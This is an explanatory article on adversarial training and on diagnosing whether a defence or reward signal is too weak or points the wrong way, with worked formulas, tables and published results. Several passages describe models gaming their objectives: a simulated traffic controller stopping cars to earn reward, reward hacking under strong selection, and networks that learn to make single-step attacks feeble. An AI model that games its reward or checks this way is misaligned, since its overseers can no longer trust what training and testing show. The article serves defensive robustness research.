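# Telling a weak defence signal from a misdirected one in adversarial training

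## How adversarial training works and how its defence signal can fail

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust by training it on inputs that an attack has altered or written to make it fail. The method developed in image recognition, where very small changes to a picture can change a network's answer. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change to the pixels too small to see. Developers of language models now apply the method to text, with attacks that write prompts instead of adjusting pixels.

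Sometimes attacks succeed about as often after adversarial training as they did before. One possible cause is an under-powered signal, meaning that the defence objective pushed the model in the right direction but too weakly to matter. Another is a misdirected signal, meaning that the objective pushed the model the wrong way or rewarded the behaviour it should have removed. Neither term is standard, and no research field has formed around the distinction. The checks that tell the two apart come from separate bodies of work on single-step training, gradient masking, min-max optimisation and the safety training of language models.

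### The min-max objective and the two standard attacks

A classifier has parameters θ, its weights, and a loss L(θ, x, y) that measures how badly it does on an input x whose correct label is y. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as one problem nested inside another:

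minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes the attacker can make. For images, S is usually a box in which no pixel may change by more than a budget ε. The maximum in the brackets is the robust loss, which is the model's loss on the worst input the attacker can produce. The formula doesn't specify a particular attack, so a robust loss near zero would rule out every attack that stays within S, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training alternates between an attack step, which searches for an input on which the current model does badly, and a weight update, which changes θ so that the model does better on that input.

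The simplest attack step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

They argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts its output by εmn. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so with m = 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the output shifts by about 9, although no input moves by more than 3% of its range.

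Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result back into the box:

x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_now, y)) )

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. A pixel of value 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in the box, so that it doesn't always search from the same place. If it started at 100, the pixel would reach the edge after four steps in one direction, and clipping would keep it there until the gradient changed sign.

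Both forms of training can work. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of ordinary loss and FGSM loss, which cut its error on FGSM-altered handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. PGD training raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network against a 20-step PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%. That drop suggests that the ordinary objective and the defence would change the same weights in different directions.

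### Two gradients of one loss

The attack step and the weight update use different gradients of the loss L, which are easy to confuse. The attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient ∇ₓL to change the input in a way that increases the loss. The defender then holds the attacked input fixed and uses the weight gradient ∇_θL to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. The input gradient has one entry per pixel, so a 28 by 28 grey image gives 784 entries. The weight gradient has one entry per weight, which is 240,000 entries for a network with 240,000 weights.

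The pseudocode in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced a form of adversarial training named TRADES, uses both the input gradient and the weight gradient. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, an inner loop takes ten steps of size 0.007 along the sign of the input gradient. A single weight update then subtracts the weight gradient, scaled by a learning rate of 0.1. The two gradients are separable enough that training can omit the input gradient. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack step with a penalty on a set of directions recomputed at each step. This takes less computation than training with three PGD steps, though multi-step training remains substantially better at large budgets.

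One gradient can therefore fail while the other appears to work. If the input gradient is useless, the attack step returns harmless inputs, and the weight update then lowers the training loss on those inputs without making the model any safer.

A weight update computed through FGSM treats the attacked input as fixed data. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that such an update cannot account for how the attacker will respond to the new weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Danskin's theorem is the usual theoretical justification for expecting the update to lower the robust loss, but Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) acknowledge in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the theorem does not strictly apply.

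### Under-powered and misdirected signals

Suppose that training minimises an ordinary task loss plus w times a defence term, and write g_task and g_def for the weight gradients of the two. Let h be the weight gradient of the robust loss as a held-out attacker estimates it, meaning an attack method or setting that serves only for testing and never produces training inputs. One step of plain gradient descent with step size s changes the weights by −s(g_task + w g_def). For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the weights (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). So

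change in robust loss ≈ −s (h·g_task + w h·g_def)

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to find which training examples had shaped a given prediction. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update for 100 test images of handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is encouraging, but they used a small network and an ordinary loss. A robust loss may curve more sharply, so the comparison is worth repeating on the model being studied. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, one should take the inner product of h with the actual change in the weights.

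The definitions now come down to a sign. A defence signal is under-powered if h·g_def is positive but too small to outweigh noise or the competing pull of the task. It is misdirected if h·g_def is negative. (Where the designers' worry is that the objective rewards the wrong behaviour, h has to come from a loss that measures the behaviour they care about, or the sign will tell them nothing.)

When h·g_task = −0.05, learning the task makes the model more vulnerable. If h·g_def = +0.02 and w = 1, the bracket is −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03, and the robust loss rises by 0.03s. Someone watching only the robustness score would see the model get worse even though the defence points the right way. The two terms cancel at w = 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and above that weight the robust loss falls. If h·g_def is −0.02 instead, the bracket is negative at every positive weight, so the robust loss rises however heavily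 the defence is weighted.

| Weight w | Change in robust loss if h·g_def = +0.02 | Change in robust loss if h·g_def = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.05s | +0.05s |
| 1 | +0.03s | +0.07s |
| 2.5 | 0 | +0.10s |
| 5 | −0.05s | +0.15s |

At w = 1 the robust loss rises in both columns, by 0.03s in one and 0.07s in the other, so you can't tell which failure has occurred from whether the robustness score rises or falls at a single weight. The score can also make a misdirected defence look helpful. If h·g_task were +0.05 and h·g_def were −0.02, the robust loss would fall at w = 1, and the defence would get credit for an improvement that it had reduced.

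The attacker used to compute h must be held out from training. If h came from the training attack on the same inputs, and the defence term were the loss under that attack, h and g_def would be the same vector. A vector's inner product with itself is never negative, so every defence would pass the check, however bad. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues show how badly a defence can fail against an attack it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, the two networks scored 90.9% and 95.1% against FGSM, but both scored 0.0% against PGD. With ordinary training, the same two designs had scored 0.8% and 3.5% against 20-step PGD, so FGSM training gave no protection against PGD.

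Scores that close to zero cannot show whether the FGSM term actively raised the PGD loss or merely failed to lower it. Better evidence on the mechanism comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which points out that single-step training has a degenerate solution: the model can score well by making the attack feeble instead of becoming robust. In its experiments, single-step attacks on models trained this way produced inputs that even undefended models classified easily. The objective had rewarded weak attacks. (When such a collapse comes suddenly in the middle of training, the literature speaks of catastrophic overfitting.)

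The TRADES experiments give a milder case, in which the defence term pointed the right way but was too weak at a low weight. The term penalises any difference between the model's output on a clean image and on its attacked version. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* reports that raising the term's weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6%. The test attack was a longer PGD run with smaller steps than the training attack, so it tested the model on new attack settings but not on a new kind of attack.

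The −0.05 in the example assumes that the task pulls against the defence. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) found conflict between the weight gradients of clean and attacked loss across several architectures and attacks. In a simple digit classifier, this conflict grew roughly with the square of the attack budget. Their measure multiplies the lengths of the two gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive whenever the directions differ, so a large value does not by itself mean that h·g_task is negative. Still, the results give some reason to expect the break-even weight to change with the budget.

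The signs can also change during training. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, studied what happens when a helper loss is added to a main loss, and their one-dimensional example applies here too. Let the main loss be (θ − 10)² and the helper θ². At θ = −20 the gradients are −60 and −40, so following the helper also lowers the main loss. At θ = 5 they are −10 and +10, so following the same helper raises the main loss. Du and colleagues warn that gradient similarity is a local measure, and that a negative reading at one step does not prove that training will end up worse. It is also noisy. In one of their image experiments, a rule that switched off the helper whenever the gradients disagreed took about 15,000 steps to block a harmful helper. Readings averaged over many batches and several stages of training are more reliable than any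 single reading.

### Opposite repairs, and a third possibility

A weak signal needs a larger weight w or more attacked inputs in each batch. Strengthening the signal also lowers accuracy on clean images. The TRADES runs that raised robust accuracy to 50.6% cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. If the signal is misdirected, strengthening it lowers clean accuracy and also makes the model less robust, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The fix is to change what the defence term rewards, or the attack that feeds it, and to lower the term's weight in the meantime. Because the natural first response to a disappointing result is to strengthen the signal, I expect missing a misdirected signal to do more harm than missing a weak one.

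A third possibility is that the robustness measurement itself is wrong. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation, run only against FGSM, that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so the figure can only reflect a poor attack. Smaller errors are harder to spot. Their own digit classifier, with no change to the model, scored 93.2% against 40 PGD steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty starting points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) finds that even a detailed record of an attack run can be insufficient on its own. The classic cause of these measurement errors is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients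 become useless to an attack although inputs that fool the model still exist. An inflated score for the old model can hide a real gain in the new one. A faulty test attack also corrupts h, and with it the sign that separates the two failures.

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first is to work out from the objective what behaviour would score best under it. The next two are to confirm that the attack step raises the loss and that the robustness score survives stronger attacks. After that, it makes sense to measure whether a weight update lowers the robust loss. Varying the defence weight comes later because each setting requires a training run, and tests against a wider range of held-out attackers come last.

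## Checking what the objective rewards

The check that uses the least compute requires no training. It scores pairs of outputs with the defence objective and counts how often the defended behaviour gets the better score. The right order of each pair should be beyond dispute, as with a refusal and a working answer to the same request for malware. An objective unrelated to the behaviour should get about half the pairs right, which for 200 pairs means 100, give or take 14 (two standard deviations). A count of 190 means the objective rewards the defended behaviour on these pairs, and a count of 40 means it is misdirected.

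The size of the reward gaps also matters. If the defended output scores higher in 190 pairs by an average of 0.02, while the reward varies by about 1 between outputs for reasons unrelated to safety, the signal is correctly directed but probably too weak. The two outputs in a pair should have similar length and style, or the count may only show that the objective rewards long answers. Some pairs should also compare a helpful answer to a harmless question with a needless refusal, because otherwise an objective that rewards every refusal would get a perfect score.

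### A reward with its sign flipped

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a fault that this test could have caught. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2 to score well with the reward model. Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so GPT-2 soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the fault only after it had finished.

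The text stayed fluent, which is odd for a bug of this kind. The training reward had two parts:

R = r − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation y of passage x, π is the probability that the trained model gives to y, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which lowers the reward when the model drifts away from ordinary language. Flipping the sign of all of R would give −r + β · log(π/ρ), which rewards drift and should end in gibberish. But OpenAI reports that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The account doesn't show the faulty code, but judging by the outcome, the second flip probably cancelled the first for the penalty alone, leaving −r − β · log(π/ρ). That objective gives its highest score to the text people would rate worst among text that still reads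 like English. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the paper on the same experiments, calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

This was ordinary fine-tuning with no attacker involved, but it is a very clear case of a misdirected signal, because giving more weight to the flipped reward would have made the text worse. If a reward model agrees with people on 80% of clear-cut pairs, flipping its sign lowers agreement to 20%, far below the 50% expected from noise. The pairs have to go through the whole pipeline, down to the number that reaches the optimiser, because a test of the reward model alone would miss a sign error in later code.

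The result of a pair test also depends on who decides the right order. On four-way comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and they agreed with the hired labellers on sentiment only 38% of the time. Pairs of similar quality therefore have no dependable order and don't belong in the test. In the summarisation work, the labellers strongly preferred a summary that copied an article's first three sentences to one written by a person, while the researchers preferred the human-written one. A reward that matched the labellers perfectly would pass a pair test that used the labellers' order and fail one that used the researchers' order.

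The pair test only finds faults that someone has thought of. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit of mentioning goblins in the company's chat models to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The audit compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The comparison is easy to run, but nobody had a reason to run it until the habit had spread over several model releases. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause.

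### The covariance test for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning draws many outputs and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An idealised version multiplies the probability of each output by the exponential of its reward:

π_s(y) = π_0(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z

Here π_0 is the current model, s is the strength of training, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy has exactly this form with s = 1/β, so a weaker penalty means stronger training.

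Let g be a safety score that doesn't depend on the reward, such as a human judgement of whether the output is harmful. Write E_0 for an average over the current model's outputs. The average safety after reweighting is

E_s[g] = E_0[ g · exp(s·r) ] / E_0[ exp(s·r) ]

Differentiating this ratio at s = 0 gives

initial rate of change = E_0[g·r] − E_0[g] · E_0[r]

which is the covariance of reward and safety. It is positive if safer outputs tend to get higher rewards and negative if they tend to get lower ones. One can therefore sample the current model's responses to attacked prompts, score each response twice, and learn which way training will first move safety. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves an exact version for any strength, in which the change in average safety equals the covariance of g with exp(s·r), divided by the average of exp(s·r). *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model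 Edits Before Training* (2026) uses covariances of this kind to predict how an edit to a reward model will change behaviour.

The safety score has to be independent of the reward for the same reason the attacker had to be held out. If the reward were also used as the safety score, their covariance would be the reward's variance, which is never negative.

Suppose the model gives eight outputs, each with a reward and a safety score of 0 or 1. The last three columns show average safety when training reweights the outputs with strength s.

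| Rewards | Safety scores | Covariance | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0 | 1,0,0,0,1,1,1,0 | −0.125 | 0.500 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| 1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0 | 1,1,1,0,1,1,0,0 | +0.0625 | 0.625 | 0.683 | 0.720 |
| 1,1,1,1,1,1,1,1 | 1,0,0,0,1,1,1,0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the top row, only one output is both safe and rewarded, so the average of g·r is 1/8. The average reward and average safety are both 0.5, so the covariance is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. The signal is misdirected, and doubling the strength from 1 to 2 lowers safety further. In the middle row, three outputs are both safe and rewarded, so the covariance is 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.625 = +0.0625. This signal is weak but correctly directed, so increasing the strength improves safety. When all rewards are equal, there is no signal to strengthen. The reward function may not distinguish between the outputs, or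 the attacks may be so weak that every response receives the maximum reward.

Eight outputs, however, are too few to rule out chance. If the four rewards in the top row were assigned to outputs at random, the covariance would be −0.125 or lower in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%. In the middle row, random assignment would give +0.0625 or higher in half of the arrangements. When half the outputs are safe and half are rewarded, the standard error for n independent outputs is roughly 0.25/√n. That is about 0.09 for eight outputs and 0.0125 for 400, so with 400 outputs a covariance of +0.0625 would be five standard errors from zero.

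The covariance should also be computed across outputs to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Suppose a harmless prompt gets two outputs with rewards 5 and 4 and safety scores 0.8 and 0.9, and a dangerous prompt gets two outputs with rewards 1 and 0 and safety scores 0.1 and 0.2. Within each prompt, the less safe output earns more, and the covariance is −0.025. Pooling all four outputs gives +0.675, because the harmless prompt has both higher rewards and safer answers. Training can't use that difference, because the model doesn't choose its prompts. Common algorithms reflect this. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* explains that the RLOO algorithm subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt, so the within-prompt covariance is what matters.

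GRPO, another algorithm of this family, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each prompt's group, so multiplying the whole reward by ten has no effect. A developer who finds a small positive covariance and tries to strengthen the signal this way will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the signal was misdirected. To strengthen it, the developer has to increase the weight of the safety part of the reward relative to the other parts.

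### Why the covariance is only a first reading

The covariance between reward and safety gives the slope of average safety at the start of training, but a rare output can reverse that slope later. For example, a set of 100 outputs might contain 50 with reward 0 and average safety 0.4, 49 with reward 1 and average safety 0.8, and one exploit with reward 5 and safety 0. The covariance is +0.072, so the reward looks sound. Average safety rises from 0.592 to 0.604 at s = 0.3, then returns to 0.592 by s = 0.5. It falls to 0.382 at s = 1, where exponential weighting makes the exploit almost half of the model's output. A random sample of eight outputs from the initial model would miss the exploit about 92% of the time.

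Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the same effect in methods that sample many outputs and select by reward. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and set true quality equal to reward, except among the top-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. True quality rose and then fell as selection strengthened. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true quality changes direction at most once as selection strengthens. For one of their methods, the turning point is where the covariance, recomputed under the reweighted outputs, reaches zero, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement on fresh samples during training. They find that the best selection strength is zero if reward and quality conflict from the start and continue to do so.

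Some exploits never appear in the first sample. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated traffic controller that earned a high reward by stopping cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers, whose behaviour was the starting point, rarely do this, so their data could not show that it earned a high reward.

The exponential rule is also approximate because it assumes that training can make one output more likely without changing the relative odds of the others. A neural network's outputs share parameters, so a weight update changes the probabilities of many outputs at once, including outputs to prompts that earned no reward. The goblins spread in this way. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Training may also fall short of the formula. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers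 estimated the best achievable reward by reweighting samples. Training on two million continuations fell significantly short of that estimate, and more training mostly closed the gap. The sign of a well-measured covariance is therefore more trustworthy than its size, and it applies only to the kinds of prompt used to measure it.

### When the attacker's loss favours harmless inputs

In image classification, the attack step can also have a misdirected objective. The min-max objective uses the same loss for attack and defence. Classification error is what ultimately matters, but it jumps from 0 to 1 and provides no useful gradient, so both sides use cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class.

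Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that substituting cross-entropy for the classification error is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, divided by ln 2 if computed with natural logarithms, is an upper bound on the error. Lowering it far enough therefore forces the error down, but an attacker can raise it while the error stays at zero.

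Their example compares two possible outputs of a classifier, where the first class is correct. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, the outputs are

A = (0.11, 0.09, 0.10, …, 0.10)
B = (0.49, 0.51, 0, …, 0)

The model classifies A correctly, because the true class has the largest probability, 0.11, and the loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. It misclassifies B, and the loss is −ln 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore pick A over B, even though only B is misclassified.

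The range of losses where this can happen depends on the number of classes. When p is above 0.5, the model's answer must be correct. With ten classes, when p is below 0.1, another class must have a higher probability, so the answer is wrong. Only losses between ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 10 = 2.30 can therefore occur with either a correct or a wrong answer, and both outputs in the example fall in this range. An attack that raises the loss above 2.30 has fooled a ten-class model whatever its objective was, so the problem only affects inputs where the attack can't raise the loss that high.

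The repair that Robey and colleagues propose is for the attacker to maximise the margin, which is the score f of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y:

M_j(x + δ) = f(x + δ)_j − f(x + δ)_y

If the margin is positive for any wrong class, the model has made an error. The attack runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin. With the numbers above, the best margin is 0.10 − 0.11 = −0.01 for A and 0.51 − 0.49 = +0.02 for B, so the attacker now picks B. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the inputs the attacker finds.

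Robey and colleagues construct a small classifier where maximizing cross-entropy fails to find an adversarial example that exists. The classifier has two inputs and three classes with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The starting point is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the point by a distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classification is still correct. The margin attack moves to (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the classification is wrong. Cross-entropy is 0.97 at the correctly classified point and 0.92 at the misclassified one, so even a perfect search for the highest cross-entropy would have returned the correctly classified point.

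This suggests a version of the pair test for attacks. The test runs both attacks on the same images, collects the cases where only the margin attack fools the model, and compares the cross-entropy of the two attacked inputs. If the input that fools the model has the higher cross-entropy, the cross-entropy objective ranked the pair correctly and the search was too weak to find that input. If it has the lower cross-entropy, the objective is misdirected and more steps won't help.

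### How much the missing guarantee matters in practice

Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each kind of attack, using the usual budget of 8 and ten steps per attack. They tested the networks against several attacks, including APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the checkpoint that did best on validation data and for the last checkpoint.

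| Training attack | Clean, best | PGD (40 steps), best | PGD (40 steps), last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Margin | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

Networks trained with cross-entropy attacks and with margin attacks are about equally robust at their best checkpoints. They differ later, when the cross-entropy network loses robustness as training continues, a problem known as robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's loss function. At the last checkpoint, the network trained with margin attacks is ahead by 5.5 points against PGD but only 1.5 against APGD.

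The margin attack also works well for testing models. On nine highly ranked robust models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and it ran about five times faster on average. Training with it takes significantly more computation than training with PGD, because it runs a separate search for each wrong class on every image.

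Robey and colleagues' own results don't support their description of standard adversarial training as ineffective. They call it ineffective because it lacks a guarantee, but that only means it could fail, and experiments have to show whether it does. In their experiments, training on cross-entropy attacks produced a network with 44.4% accuracy under APGD, and training on margin attacks did no better at the best checkpoint.

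*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) reports experiments in which the attacker uses a reflected loss. In a two-class problem, let z be positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. The ordinary loss is ln(1 + e^−z), and the reflected loss is −ln(1 + e^z), which is a lower bound on the error. Both losses fall as z rises, so they rank every attacked input in the same order, but their gradients differ in size. At z = 6, where the model is confident and right, the slope is about 0.0025 for the ordinary loss and about 0.9975 for the reflected loss, or about 400 times steeper. An attack whose steps scale with the gradient will therefore hardly move the input under the ordinary loss.

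The results on handwritten zeros and ones fit this explanation. FGSM, which ignores the size of the gradient, caused a 23.6% error rate on an undefended network with either loss, so the ordinary loss's gradient pointed in the right direction. A form of PGD whose steps scale with the gradient caused a 0.3% error rate with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected one, because the ordinary loss's gradient was too small.

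Training on the weak attack still cut errors under the strong reflected attack from 25.6% to 3.4%, while training on the reflected attack itself cut them to 0.8%. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they found no significant difference between the two losses. At a budget of 8 and 16 attack steps, robust accuracy was 48.9% with the ordinary loss and 48.8% with the reflected one.

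The CIFAR-10 comparison has two weaknesses. The attack targeted only the most likely wrong class, and Mianjy and Arora show that this can fail. In their example, three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0. No permitted change lifts the second class above the first, but a change of 0.3 lifts the third class to 3. The runs also lasted only 20 epochs (passes through the training data), whereas the robust overfitting that Robey and colleagues observed began after epoch 100. The results therefore don't show whether the margin prevents robust overfitting, but they suggest that the choice of attack loss matters little in short runs. A developer whose model's robustness has stalled should therefore count misranked pairs before trying the more compute-intensive attack.

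## Checking that the attack step raises the loss

An attack can have the right objective and still fail to achieve it. FGSM and PGD should both leave the model with a higher loss than it had before the attack, and comparing the two losses on each example shows whether they did. Let η be the random offset at which the attack starts (zero for plain FGSM) and δ the change that the attack then adds. The check computes

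change in loss = L(θ, x + η + δ, y) − L(θ, x + η, y)

and counts the examples for which the result is negative. In single-step training this costs almost nothing, because the attack step already computes the loss at the starting point and the weight update computes it at the end point. Both losses must come from the same weights and the same dropout pattern (dropout switches off random units during training), or the loss may change for reasons unrelated to the attack.

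The number of examples on which the loss fell is more informative than the average change in loss. If an attack raises the loss by 0.5 on 95 examples and lowers it by 2 on the other five, the average change is +0.375, which looks healthy even though the attack made five examples easier. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) calls examples whose loss falls "abnormal adversarial examples".

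### How a step overshoots

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the starting point only. Suppose that every pixel moves a distance a in the direction FGSM picks, and that the loss then changes by

change in loss = a − 50a²

FGSM uses only the first term, which is the slope. The second term is the curvature, and it grows with the square of the step size.

| Step a | Change in loss | Slope at the end point |
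|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | +0.004 | +0.5 |
| 0.010 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 0.020 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | −0.018 | −2.1 |
| 10/255 ≈ 0.039 | −0.038 | −2.9 |

With the usual budget of 8/255, FGSM lowers the loss by about 0.018. A step of 0.01 would have raised it by 0.005, the maximum along this line. PGD with steps of 2/255 stays within the region of higher loss that FGSM steps past. Its first step reaches 0.008, where the loss is up by 0.0048 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches 0.016, where the loss is up by 0.0034 and the slope is negative, so the third step reverses direction, and the loss remains higher than at the start wherever PGD stops.

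The table also shows that whether a longer step helps depends on how the attack is failing. An attack that stops at 0.005 is too weak and would improve with a longer step, but one that lands at 8/255 has already gone too far, and lengthening its step to 10/255 doubles the damage.

The slope at the end point shows where the peak was. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive a formula for a loss that is quadratic along the attack direction:

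best step = a / (1 − r)

Here r is the slope at the end point divided by the slope at the start. In the example r is −2.14, so the best step is 0.0314/3.14 = 0.01, which matches the table. Computing the end slope takes little extra work, because the backward pass already run for the weight update only has to continue one layer further, to the input.

Growing curvature also changes the sign of the slope before it lowers the loss below its starting value. With the step fixed at 8/255 and the coefficient of a² rising from zero, the slope at the end of the step turns negative when the coefficient passes 16, but the loss doesn't fall below its starting value until the coefficient passes 32. We should therefore expect a gradient-based warning sign to change before the count of abnormal examples does.

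### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks in FGSM training can develop this kind of curvature very suddenly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, FGSM and PGD were nearly interchangeable, and the average PGD loss never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would mistake it for a gain in robustness.

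Teymourian and colleagues point out that in some runs FGSM accuracy even rises above clean accuracy. In those runs, the attack is helping the model classify inputs correctly.

Clean accuracy gives no warning either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. On harder datasets, clean accuracy can end up very low. When Teymourian and colleagues trained with plain FGSM, clean accuracy finished at 36.5% on PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images, and 16.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

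The name "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead, because the network overfits to the attack, not to the training images. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, FGSM accuracy rose on both training and test images at the collapse. The collapse is also far more sudden than robust overfitting.

Starting the attack from a random point raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses, but doesn't prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still 0% at 10/255. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. The sign check is therefore worth running on short multi-step attacks too.

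A sweep over step sizes shows the damage in a trained network. It needs one gradient per image and one forward pass for each step size. The table gives test accuracies (%) that Teymourian and colleagues report for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with FGSM and one with ten-step PGD.

| Attack budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
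|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't rise with the budget. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy rises from 38.2% to 91.3% between 3/255 and 5/255, which proves that FGSM is failing at 5/255. The network resists some step sizes and fails at others, a pattern that Teymourian and colleagues call epsilon overfitting, after the symbol ε for the budget. The PGD-trained network's accuracy has no such peak.

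### Why the weight update doesn't repair the fault

As *Ensemble Adversarial Training* pointed out, a network can do well in single-step training by weakening the attack. It can shape its loss surface so that the loss is low at the one point where FGSM lands. The points between the original input and that point remain vulnerable, but FGSM skips them.

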